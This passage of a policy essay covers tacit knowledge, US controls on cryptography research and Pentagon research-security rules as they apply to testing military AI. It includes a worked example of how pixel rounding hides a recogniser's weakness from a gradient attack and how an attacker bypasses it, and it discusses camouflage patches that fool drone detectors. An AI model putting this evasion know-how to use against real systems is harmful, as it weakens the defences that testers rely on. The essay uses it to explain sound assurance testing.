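where A₀ is its starting size, f is its frequency and Q is a measure of the crystal's quality. At 40,000 vibrations per second, a crystal with the Russian team's best Q of 400 million keeps 69% of its vibration after 20 minutes. With a Q of 50 million, about the highest that anyone else had measured, it keeps 5%.

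The hard part was hanging the crystal so that its energy didn't leak into the support. Researchers from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow team still failed, even after trying 20 suspensions over three weeks. The crystal the Russian had left them then turned out to be worse than he had said. He came back with another in June 1999, and after a week's work they measured a Q above 100 million. One of the Glasgow researchers later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian help.

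The visits built trust well before they produced a result. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow team believed the Russian figures although they had not yet seen a high reading, so they kept trying.

Collins defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or words. He distinguishes five kinds. The AI testing examples in this table are hypothetical.

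| Kind | Why a paper leaves it out | Example in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it secret or lacks space | Thirty attacks that failed before the published one worked |
| Mismatched salience | Author and reader pay attention to different details | The team shrank every image before the test |
| Ostensive | It is easier to point at than to describe | What a doubtful label looks like in a grainy night picture |
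| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't realise that a habit matters | Putting all the images from one flight in the same dataset |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | Sensing that a score is too good to be true |

### Designing a bomb and trusting it

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from historical records and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They say that if all design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, anyone who tried later would partly have to reinvent the weapons. Writing in The Independent, they recounted that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

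The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but the parts of its stored weapons still age and need replacing. Gusterson (2005) describes how even a new glue could make designers fear that a weapon would no longer work. They need assurance that it still works but can't set it off to check. Drone testers need similar assurance when a developer retrains the drone's recogniser, but they can run their tests again.

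People often cite an American experiment as evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified information. Public knowledge was enough for them to produce one, but they didn't have to build the bomb or persuade an air force that it would go off when it should and never by accident.

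### Which safety technology did the United States share?

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a state can share a simple safety device with a rival government by explaining roughly how it works, as American officials did with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and leaving the rest to the rival's engineers. He argues that a complex device requires sustained contact between the two sides' engineers, so that they can pass on tacit knowledge without giving away weapon secrets.

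Early permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, were fairly separate from the warhead. Engineers later built them so deeply into the warhead that detailed advice on fitting a lock could reveal how the warhead worked.

Ding's later cases fit his argument. The United States withheld PALs from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, when American engineers had little contact with their counterparts in either country. But it shared complex methods with Russia between 1994 and 2007, when the two countries' weapons laboratories worked closely together.

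Four cases that the author selected are weak evidence for a general rule. The United States shared in two of them and withheld in two. An irrelevant factor present in two of the four would have a one in six chance of matching the two cases of sharing. With three independent factors of this kind, the chance that at least one would match is 42% (1 − (5/6)³). To do better than counting cases, a researcher has to find out why officials decided as they did.

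### Contact or politics?

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives one such account for China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He describes a Chinese request for help with PALs in 1982, which Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, carried to Washington after visiting China's nuclear test site. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

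Politics also limited the exchanges of the 1990s. Hecker's Chinese hosts had expressed particular interest in weapons safety, and in 1994 he recommended cooperation on it. But the State Department restricted the initial work to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from several agencies supervised it. Most of Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. As a result, Los Alamos lost the ties it had built with China's weapons scientists.

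The exchanges with the weapons laboratories ended in 1999, when a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs. China later offered to resume the exchanges if Washington stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hecker, officials in the Bush administration would agree only to state that it had been legal.

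These events suggest that politics explains the China case at least as well as technical complexity does. Politics also helps explain the contact that Ding emphasises in the Russian case, because the Soviet Union had just collapsed and Washington urgently wanted to secure its weapons and nuclear materials. But politics can't be the whole explanation, since the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs at the height of the Cold War.

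The explanations may also be connected. Los Alamos hoped that years of work on less sensitive subjects would build enough trust to discuss weapons safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the case of PALs that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But RAND considers it safer to discuss risk-management protocols and incident reporting with China than technical matters. Much of the material on protocols and reporting can be written down, so these discussions would help a rival least with what is hardest to learn alone.

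Ding's cases also concern what American officials were willing to share rather than what Chinese engineers could learn. An American refusal doesn't show that Chinese engineers had to do without PALs, since Los Alamos thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with them. It also doesn't show that the engineers couldn't have built one from published descriptions.

### What China wanted from the laboratories

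Hecker believes China was "much more after the 'how' rather than the 'what'". In 1981 a Chinese vice premier asked Louis Rosen, a Los Alamos physicist, how to catch up with Western science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year. The vice premier then asked whether Los Alamos would take some of them, and it did.

The clearest benefit to assurance came in nuclear safeguards, which account for nuclear material so that none goes missing. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories. Hecker credits them with forming the foundation of China's safeguards system. American engineers lost direct contact with China's weapons facilities after 1999, but those facilities could still learn from China's civilian institute, which kept working with the Americans.

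Hecker helped create these exchanges and wants more of them, so he has a reason to emphasise their value. But his account also contains evidence that published descriptions can be enough. After nuclear testing ended, American laboratories had to maintain confidence in their warheads by combining old test data, computer simulation and new experiments. They published widely on this approach. China's weapons academy appears to have adopted it after the exchanges collapsed, and to have built similar experimental facilities.

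Even so, China used more than papers. It recruited scientists who had trained in the West, and its weapons laboratories continued to work with Russian ones. The academy also opened its own graduate school, partly to preserve tacit knowledge as older scientists retired. The school had 1,266 students at the end of 2021.

China couldn't copy the results of American nuclear tests. It had conducted 45 or 46 tests, and the United States 1,054. Hecker expects this gap to make it very hard for China to field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s. Similarly, a military that reads a published method for testing drones still has to test its own drones to get results.

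### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

Stealth aircraft are a stronger example of learning from print. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. The US Air Force translated his book in 1971. At Lockheed, Denys Overholser used the theory in a computer program that predicted how strongly an aircraft made of flat panels would reflect radar. Although nobody at Lockheed had worked with Ufimtsev, the program helped the company design the aircraft that led to the F-117.

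However, Lockheed already had engineers who built aircraft and measured radar reflections, and they could check the calculation by putting a model on a test range. The theory was explicit, and the company supplied the practical knowledge itself. The Academy of Military Science was in a similar position when it improved Beihang's vehicle camouflage. It needed the published work but could test the result with its own photographs.

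China also searches for such work systematically. *China's STI Operations* (2021), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, describes state organisations whose staff monitor foreign scientific literature and pass on what Chinese users need. This makes useful American papers less likely to go unread in China. But a translator can't supply details that the author never wrote down, and China's effort to bring scientists home suggests that its leaders didn't expect the literature to be sufficient.

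### How much of AI testing is explicit?

AI assurance is easier to write down than laser building. Collins notes that a difficult procedure can become routine when somebody packages it so that others can use it without special skill. An open test library does this, since working code includes the small choices that a paper leaves out. A shared benchmark lets a distant team check whether it gets the same score. This removes much of Collins's mismatched salience.

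A bad robustness test can look like a success, because it tends to make the recogniser look better than it is. Both of Collins's cases, by contrast, had a built-in warning, since a badly made laser doesn't work and a badly hung crystal usually gives a low reading.

Suppose a supplier adds a step to the 10,000-pixel toy recogniser that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 50. A tiny change to a pixel now usually makes no difference to the score. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the one-step attack, which relies on it, leaves the image unchanged. The score stays at 150, and the tester reports that the attack failed.

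An enemy could ignore the rounding and use the original weights to shift every pixel by 2 units. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 4% of the pixels, or 400, cross a rounding boundary and change by 50. The score falls by 400 × 50 × 0.01 = 200, the same as before the supplier added the rounding.

An experienced tester who suspects that an attack is faulty might raise ε, the limit on how much it can change each pixel, to 255. An attacker with that much freedom could turn every picture black, so accuracy should collapse. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Some researchers used to know this check from experience, but anyone can put it in a manual or a program, where a rival can learn it.

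Other judgements are harder to put in a paper. The test team has to decide whether its decoys resemble what an enemy would use, and whether a strange result in snow justifies another week of flights. People can write down examples of such decisions, but the next weapon may raise a question that none of them covers. A military can develop this judgement without a foreign teacher, by testing its own systems and learning from failures in service, but it will probably take longer and make more mistakes.

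No study appears to have compared a military test team that learned only from papers with a comparable team that also worked with experts. The argument that AI assurance depends partly on tacit knowledge therefore rests on analogy and on how easily a tester can miss a faulty attack.

### Could an AI assistant replace experience?

An AI assistant can answer questions that a paper doesn't. A novice who asks it why rounding made a recogniser look robust might get a correct explanation immediately.

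The best experimental evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core task, a sequence of steps modelled on making a virus from its genetic code.

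The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful effect. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −9 to +6. The group with AI help did better at growing cells, at 69% against 55%, although this difference could be due to chance.

The trial differs greatly from weapons assurance. Its participants were beginners doing delicate work by hand, while a military would assign trained engineers to a job done largely on computers. The models used date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more useful for teaching.

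Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, studied work closer to that of an AI test team. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one paper, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

This fits the distinction between running a test and judging it, but two projects can't establish how often agents fail. Academic research also differs from deciding whether a drone is safe to use. The agents didn't have to interpret secret flight records, and no enemy was trying to mislead them. Experts also checked the agents' work in both projects, whereas a military with only papers and an AI assistant might have nobody able to reject a bad result.

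## What happened when the United States tried to restrict open cryptography research?

The US government never managed to stop civilian researchers from publishing on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, but it delayed two inventions for months and reportedly persuaded a few authors to withdraw papers. The dispute began in the late 1970s, when university researchers began working in a field the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, so a published discovery could make either job harder.

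### A secret agreed in public

In 1976, according to Stanford CIS, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography". Until then, two people exchanging coded messages normally had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Diffie and Hellman showed how to agree on one even while an eavesdropper listened.

Both people know a prime number p and another number g. One chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other chooses b and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by p again. Both get the remainder for gᵃᵇ, which becomes the key. With p = 29, g = 2, a = 5 and b = 12, they send 3 and 7, and both get 16. An eavesdropper who sees 3 and 7 can find a by trying every possibility, but this would take far too long when p has hundreds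 of digits.

### The letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that papers on cryptography might break arms-export law. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treated cryptographic devices, and technical data about them, as munitions. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

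Hellman was due to present work at an IEEE symposium that October. According to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Stanford's lawyer told him that applying the rules to research was unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle the matter. At the symposium, professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally, and the government took no action.

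The Justice Department agreed with much of the Stanford lawyer's view. In May 1978 its Office of Legal Counsel advised that ITAR was unconstitutional where it imposed a prior restraint (a ban before publication) on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. The office thought a review with precise rules and procedural safeguards might be lawful. The government kept the opinion private until a House subcommittee released it in 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed with the opinion and told the subcommittee that his agency was not bound by it.

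The State Department tried to clarify the rules in February 1980. Researchers didn't need approval to publish in the United States, but they could still need a licence to show foreigners an algorithm with an advanced cryptographic use. The committee thought this clarified little.

### Two secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government stronger powers. If a defence agency judged that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office had to withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep it secret. The office issued 243 such orders in fiscal year 1979, but 200 of them covered applications that were already marked as classified.

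In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering a device for protecting computer data. He risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. He also had to name everyone to whom he had sent his technical report, although his department's secretary might have given it to anyone who asked. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June, after newspapers across the country covered the case.

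At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order on a voice scrambler designed by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that several companies had expressed interest in the scrambler and that the order stopped the inventors from marketing it. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in 1980.

Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already public. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, preferring to err on the side of security. The NSA then required a board of senior employees to agree to any new order. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

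The law was also poorly targeted. Inman said there would have been no secrecy order if Davida had published in an academic journal. An inventor who applied for a patent could therefore face prison for disclosing an idea that a colleague could legally publish.

### What each side feared

In October 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and three months later he set out his case in a speech. He feared that academics would rediscover the NSA's ways of breaking codes, and that foreign governments would then improve their own codes. He also feared that academics would publish principles used in American equipment and so help others to attack it. Codes stay in service for a long time. Wallerstein reports that some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last through 2030.

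Inman proposed restricting only a "central core" of information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court and compensation for anyone who lost money.

Researchers answered that a free society shouldn't require scientists to clear their ideas with an intelligence agency. They also argued that businesses and private citizens needed good codes, that academic work was unlikely to break the NSA's codes, and that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits. Davida added that basic research couldn't be separated from applications, since a microprocessor could turn a theoretical procedure into a working machine almost overnight. Wallerstein also argues for openness on security grounds, since foreign agents might sabotage American business data and companies without strong encryption would be easier targets.

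Inman told the House subcommittee in 1980 that none of the ideas from public researchers were new to the government. His staff worried about what the same people might discover in the next ten years. If he was right, the NSA had a lead to protect. But his claim also suggests that a capable foreign government could find the same ideas without American help. The agency's warning was more persuasive when applied to countries that lacked good mathematicians. Inman said that a congressional intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country lost vital information through publication, but he couldn't describe them in public.

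A Commerce Department report in early 1980 found that publication was usually a poor way to transfer technology if the reader had no contact with the author. This finding fits the evidence on tacit knowledge from lasers and sapphire crystals. Codes are a partial exception for the reason Davida gave: a programmer can follow a published algorithm without visiting the inventor's laboratory.

### Pressure through grants and requests

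The NSA also tried to influence research through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of it. In April 1977 two NSA officials suggested to the NSF that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had already looked into this and found no directive that covered research. It agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals, but still decided which ones to fund.

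In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it wouldn't fund parts of his proposal. Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told the journal *Science* that his agency wanted to fund the work itself and that the proposal seemed a good one to start with. According to Wallerstein, however, the NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared that the agency might classify his findings and cut off his funds if he objected.

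The foundation approved Adleman's grant that December, with a clause requiring him to report potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to the same clause in a grant for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

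Informal requests may have kept more papers out of print than any law did. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the subcommittee that NSA officials had caused three articles to be withheld in the journal's first three years. One described how to break an obsolete cipher machine. Another was Deavours's own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers solved Germany's Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent the NSA a copy as a courtesy, and about three months later an official asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us".

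### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. It first met in March 1980 and had nine members, including Davida and the NSA's general counsel. No member sought a security clearance for the work, so the academics had to take it on faith that publication could be dangerous. The House committee criticised the group for this and noted that as late as September 1980 nobody had given it the Justice Department's opinion.

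The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under the voluntary plan in Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (1981), an author sent a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency promptly returned it with any requests for changes, cuts or a delay, and explained them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-person committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the result. Only Davida dissented, warning that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

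By 1982, when Wallerstein wrote, the scheme had handled about 46 papers, a large number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA saw security implications in two of them, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein doesn't say whether the authors cut anything, but the scheme can't have changed more than a few papers by then.

The low number of disputes doesn't show that the scheme protected any secrets. An author with an alarming result could skip the review, and journal referees might already have a copy by the time the NSA objected. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation.

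### The Corson report

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academy of Sciences panel on scientific secrecy in general. The panel's 1982 report is informally named after its chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

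The panel would have restricted university research only if it met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with little time between a discovery and its use. It had to have a direct military application, or have both civil and military uses and involve production techniques. Access to it had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. The United States had to be the only source, or any other source had to be a friendly country with equally secure controls. Three years later, National Security Decision Directive 189 made openness the default for federally funded fundamental research.

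### The end of most export controls

Controls on encryption products and software lasted much longer than the dispute over papers. A report by the ACM (1994), a society of computing professionals, describes a voluntary programme for encrypting telephone calls that the White House announced in April 1993. The devices would use strong encryption, but the government would arrange for copies of the keys to be kept so that investigators could still listen. Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, but the National Research Council's *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) cautioned that ending the export controls wouldn't by itself guarantee them foreign customers.

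At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had already sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case.

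In January 2000 the government changed its rules so that people could publish encryption source code online if they notified officials, and companies could export most commercial encryption products after a technical review. That April an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but most of the controls ended because officials changed the rules, not because of a final court judgment.

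### Is AI robustness a similar case?

In AI robustness research, as in cryptography, researchers look for attacks to build defences, and civilians need the results. Inman's two fears also apply, since a published attack could prompt a rival to fix its own recogniser or help the rival fool an American one.

Publication helps defenders more in cryptography than in image recognition, however. A good code stays secure when everyone knows the method, as long as the key is secret. Doubling the length of the key squares the number of values an attacker has to try, so going from 40 binary digits to 80 raises it from about a trillion to about a trillion trillion. Image recognition has no comparable defense, because adversarial training protects only against the changes it covers. The Pentagon therefore has less reason than the NSA had to fear that open research will make a rival's systems unbreakable,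 and more reason to worry about attacks on its own.

The NSA was also far ahead of civilian researchers in at least some areas. When IBM sought permission to export the code that became a federal standard in 1977, it learned that it had unknowingly used classified design principles. The Pentagon has no obvious such lead in AI assurance, and its testing seems immature.

Voluntary review would be much harder to run for AI. Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers, one technically expert agency and few troublesome papers. Going by NIST's count, researchers publish roughly 3,200 papers a year on attacks and defences in machine learning. If reviewers objected to the same share of papers as the NSA did, they would have to settle about 140 disputes a year. China also publishes more than the United States on adversarial machine learning, so a purely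 American scheme would miss much of the field. For the same reason, the subject would fail the Corson panel's fourth condition.

A request to keep research secret can also reveal what it was meant to hide. Inman complained that the order on Nicolai's scrambler had become an advertisement for it, because buyers could assume that anything the NSA wanted to suppress worked. Similarly, if the Pentagon asked a university to withhold one camouflage pattern out of 50, the researchers could guess that it worked on American drones.

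## What do American research rules leave open, and what have they closed?

American rules still let anyone read most published university research, including work on AI robustness that the Pentagon pays for. The newer restrictions limit who may help produce it. The Pentagon now refuses to fund university research done jointly with institutions on a growing set of lists, and in 2026 it pressed 30 universities to end such ties. A Chinese military engineer can still read the papers but has fewer chances to work with the researchers who write them.

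### The 1985 directive and the export rules

The Reagan administration set the basic policy in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defined fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering that researchers normally publish and share widely. The results are to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government has to classify the work. The directive bans restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", as quoted in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown.

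This leaves officials few options between classifying a result and letting the team publish it. If a university team with Pentagon funding finds a pattern that fools a popular open detector, officials can't simply ask the team to keep it within the profession under the directive. But the exception for statutes allows Congress to add restrictions, and Congress has since done so.

The export rules follow the same policy. An American university may need a licence to explain controlled technology to a foreign citizen in its own laboratory, because the rules treat the explanation as a "deemed export". But a federal regulation, 15 CFR 734.8, exempts technology that arises during fundamental research or results from it, if the researchers intend to publish it. A university can therefore usually let a Chinese doctoral student join a robustness project without a licence.

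The project loses this exemption if the researchers accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. For example, a company might lend the team an unreleased detector on condition that nobody publishes how it works. The 60-day security review in Leonard Adleman's 1980 cryptography grant would probably raise the same problem today. A team that loses the exemption may need a licence, depending on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use.

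A publication limit can also keep foreign students out of the laboratory, which gives universities a practical reason to refuse such limits, apart from any belief in open science.

### New limits on research partners

In 2025 some Pentagon officials still defended the directive's approach, arguing that research should remain open as long as it was "neither controlled nor classified" (The Independent, *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, 2025). The House Select Committee on China objected that this standard left out who was doing the research, and cited the joint papers described earlier.

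In section 238 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, Congress barred the Pentagon from awarding universities grants or contracts specifically for fundamental research in collaboration with certain foreign academic institutions or their employees. According to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026), the ban covers institutions on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions it considers a risk to the research it funds. Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act extended the ban to that year's funds. A Pentagon official can waive the ban for a single grant or contract in the interests of national security.

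Lawmakers rejected some much broader proposals. According to the American Institute of Physics, one would have stopped any university doing Pentagon-funded research from signing contracts with "covered" countries or foreign entities of concern. Another would have barred the lead researchers on defence projects from working with such entities for three years. Section 215 lasts only one year, but the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill would extend the limit again, according to Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation.

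The Pentagon added its own restrictions in a memorandum from Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering. The Pentagon dates the memorandum 7 January 2026, but the House committee dates it 9 December. It bars fundamental research awards to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. AIP reports that it also bars funding for entities with a documented history of patent or intellectual property theft.

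The memorandum also ordered annual spot checks of research awards and a shared repository of risk reviews, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* (the administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War). The Pentagon is also to assess the damage in selected cases that the House Select Committee on China raised, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). These assessments could be more useful than counts of joint papers if they establish what a Chinese partner learned.

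In March 2026 the Department of War (2026) updated its decision matrix, a guide for reviewing research proposals. The new matrix prohibits universities from using Pentagon funds for fundamental research that involves collaboration with entities on any of 13 federal lists or that uses their equipment. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) notes that the previous version referred to only four lists. But reviewers now look back five years instead of ten.

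The matrix goes further than Section 215, which covers only academic institutions on the Section 1286 list. The additional prohibitions come from Pentagon memoranda rather than the statute, so a university might argue that they conflict with Directive 189. The Pentagon could answer that declining to fund a project doesn't restrict a researcher who finds other funding.

### Which institutions are on the list?

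In July 2026 the Department of War published a new Section 1286 list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes the National University of Defense Technology, all the Seven Sons universities (among them Beihang), and large civilian universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

Some entries are narrower and cover only part of a university. The Pentagon lists a defence laboratory at Shenzhen University whose name begins with "ATR", the usual abbreviation for automatic target recognition, but not the university itself. It lists Tsinghua's centre for international security but not Tsinghua, which has a larger number of highly cited AI safety articles than any other organisation. The Academy of Military Medical Sciences is listed, but the Academy of Military Science, whose staff improved on Beihang's camouflage,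 doesn't appear under its own name, though it could be on one of the other 12 lists.

A ban based on these lists is simple to apply, but it separates institutions more sharply than the evidence justifies. An American professor can't use a Pentagon grant to work with a Fudan statistician on crop forecasts, but might be able to use one to study adversarial patches with a Tsinghua engineer. Adding Tsinghua to the lists would remove that inconsistency but also cut off one of the strongest sources of published safety research.

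### A hypothetical robustness project

Suppose an American professor asks the Pentagon to fund a study of printed patches that hide vehicles from drones. The proposal names the professor and two colleagues as key researchers, and they plan to publish everything. Before making the award, Pentagon staff review the researchers' disclosures and may check their publications, CVs and university web pages. The table applies the 2026 matrix to different links the researchers might have with Beihang.

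| Link with Beihang | Result |
|---|---|
| A Beihang laboratory would do part of the project | The Pentagon can't fund it |
| The team would use Beihang's equipment | The Pentagon can't fund it |
| The professor held a visiting post at Beihang three years ago | Funding is possible with mitigation |
| The professor wrote a paper with a Beihang scientist three years ago | Funding is possible with mitigation |
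| The professor was once a student at Beihang | Student status doesn't count as an affiliation |
| The team tests a detector against Beihang's published camouflage | No restriction in the matrix applies |

Mitigation means reducing the risk, and officials decide case by case what it requires. The professor might, for example, agree not to write more papers with Beihang colleagues during the project. Under the matrix, co-authorship alone is not sufficient cause to deny funding.

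Checking co-authors can still be a lot of work. If each of the three researchers publishes six papers a year with five outside co-authors, five years of papers contain 3 × 6 × 5 × 5 = 450 entries to check against 13 lists. If one entry in 200 named someone at a listed institution, and the entries were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁵⁰, or about 90%. The real chance would be lower because people often write with the same co-authors, but a large team could still expect questions.

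The lists can also change after the work is finished. Reviewers use the version in force at the time, so a paper from 2023 may require mitigation because a co-author's university joined the list in 2026.

Suppose the Pentagon approves the project and puts no limits on publication. A Chinese doctoral student at the American university can help run it. The team prints 40 patterns, finds one that works and publishes it with the code. The Pentagon's marking rules normally allow publication like this for fundamental research.

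An engineer at Beihang can download the paper the day it appears, but she has lost the chance to be in the laboratory while the team found out why the other 39 patterns failed. She can email the professor, but the Pentagon warns researchers that collaborating with someone from a listed institution may harm their eligibility for federal funding. The professor may not know when a helpful reply becomes collaboration, and so may not answer.

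DARPA's GARD program, whose robustness tools anyone can use, followed a similar route from Pentagon funding to public release.

### The audits of 30 universities

The matrix mainly concerns new awards. In August 2026 the Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to review their existing ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture with support from Beijing. The universities had two weeks to report. To remain eligible for federal research funding, they also had to end problematic partnerships and assess whether they had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research (Department of War, 2026).

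The Pentagon didn't name the universities, but an unnamed official said they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, according to CityNews' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college and university presidents, complained that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped develop the first version of the list, and she said most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She also worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

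On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified. The audits led to "more than 80 termination-related actions", some of which were precautionary and involved organisations that weren't on the list (announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026)). The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes these actions as the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities.

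The Pentagon's count of actions may overstate how many partnerships with Chinese institutions ended, because ending one partnership might take several actions and the list also includes Russian and Iranian institutions. Even if every action ended a separate partnership, the average would be fewer than three per university, which would fit Spreitzer's account that most universities had already left such partnerships. The Pentagon also didn't say what the partners had been studying, so the total doesn't show how much work on AI testing stopped.

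### The SIRA Act

Representative John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, and Senator Jim Banks want a similar ban across the government. In May 2026 they introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which would bar the use of any federal research money in collaborations with entities on US restricted lists. Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research* reports that agencies could grant limited waivers for national security, scientific advancement or public health, but would have to notify Congress. On 19 October Moolenaar was still calling on Congress to pass the bill.

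The SIRA Act differs most from the Pentagon's matrix in its treatment of authorship. The law firm Choate (2026) explains that the bill defines "research collaboration" to include co-authorship, data sharing, visiting posts and joint supervision of students. The matrix would require mitigation for the professor's joint paper with a Beihang scientist. The bill would prohibit the paper if federal money supported it, unless an agency granted a waiver.

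In October the House Select Committee on China answered the bill's critics in *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The report rejects claims that universities can police themselves and that stronger safeguards would undermine academic freedom, slow innovation or impose excessive paperwork. The committee also released more than 700 pages of records from investigations at the National Science Foundation. Some of the investigations involved researchers who had not disclosed foreign jobs or payments from Chinese institutions.

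Those cases are good evidence against relying on universities alone, but weaker evidence for banning declared co-authorship, because the connection is already visible in a joint paper's author list. Better enforcement of disclosure rules would address the concealed jobs without stopping joint papers on topics such as how to test a detector in fog.

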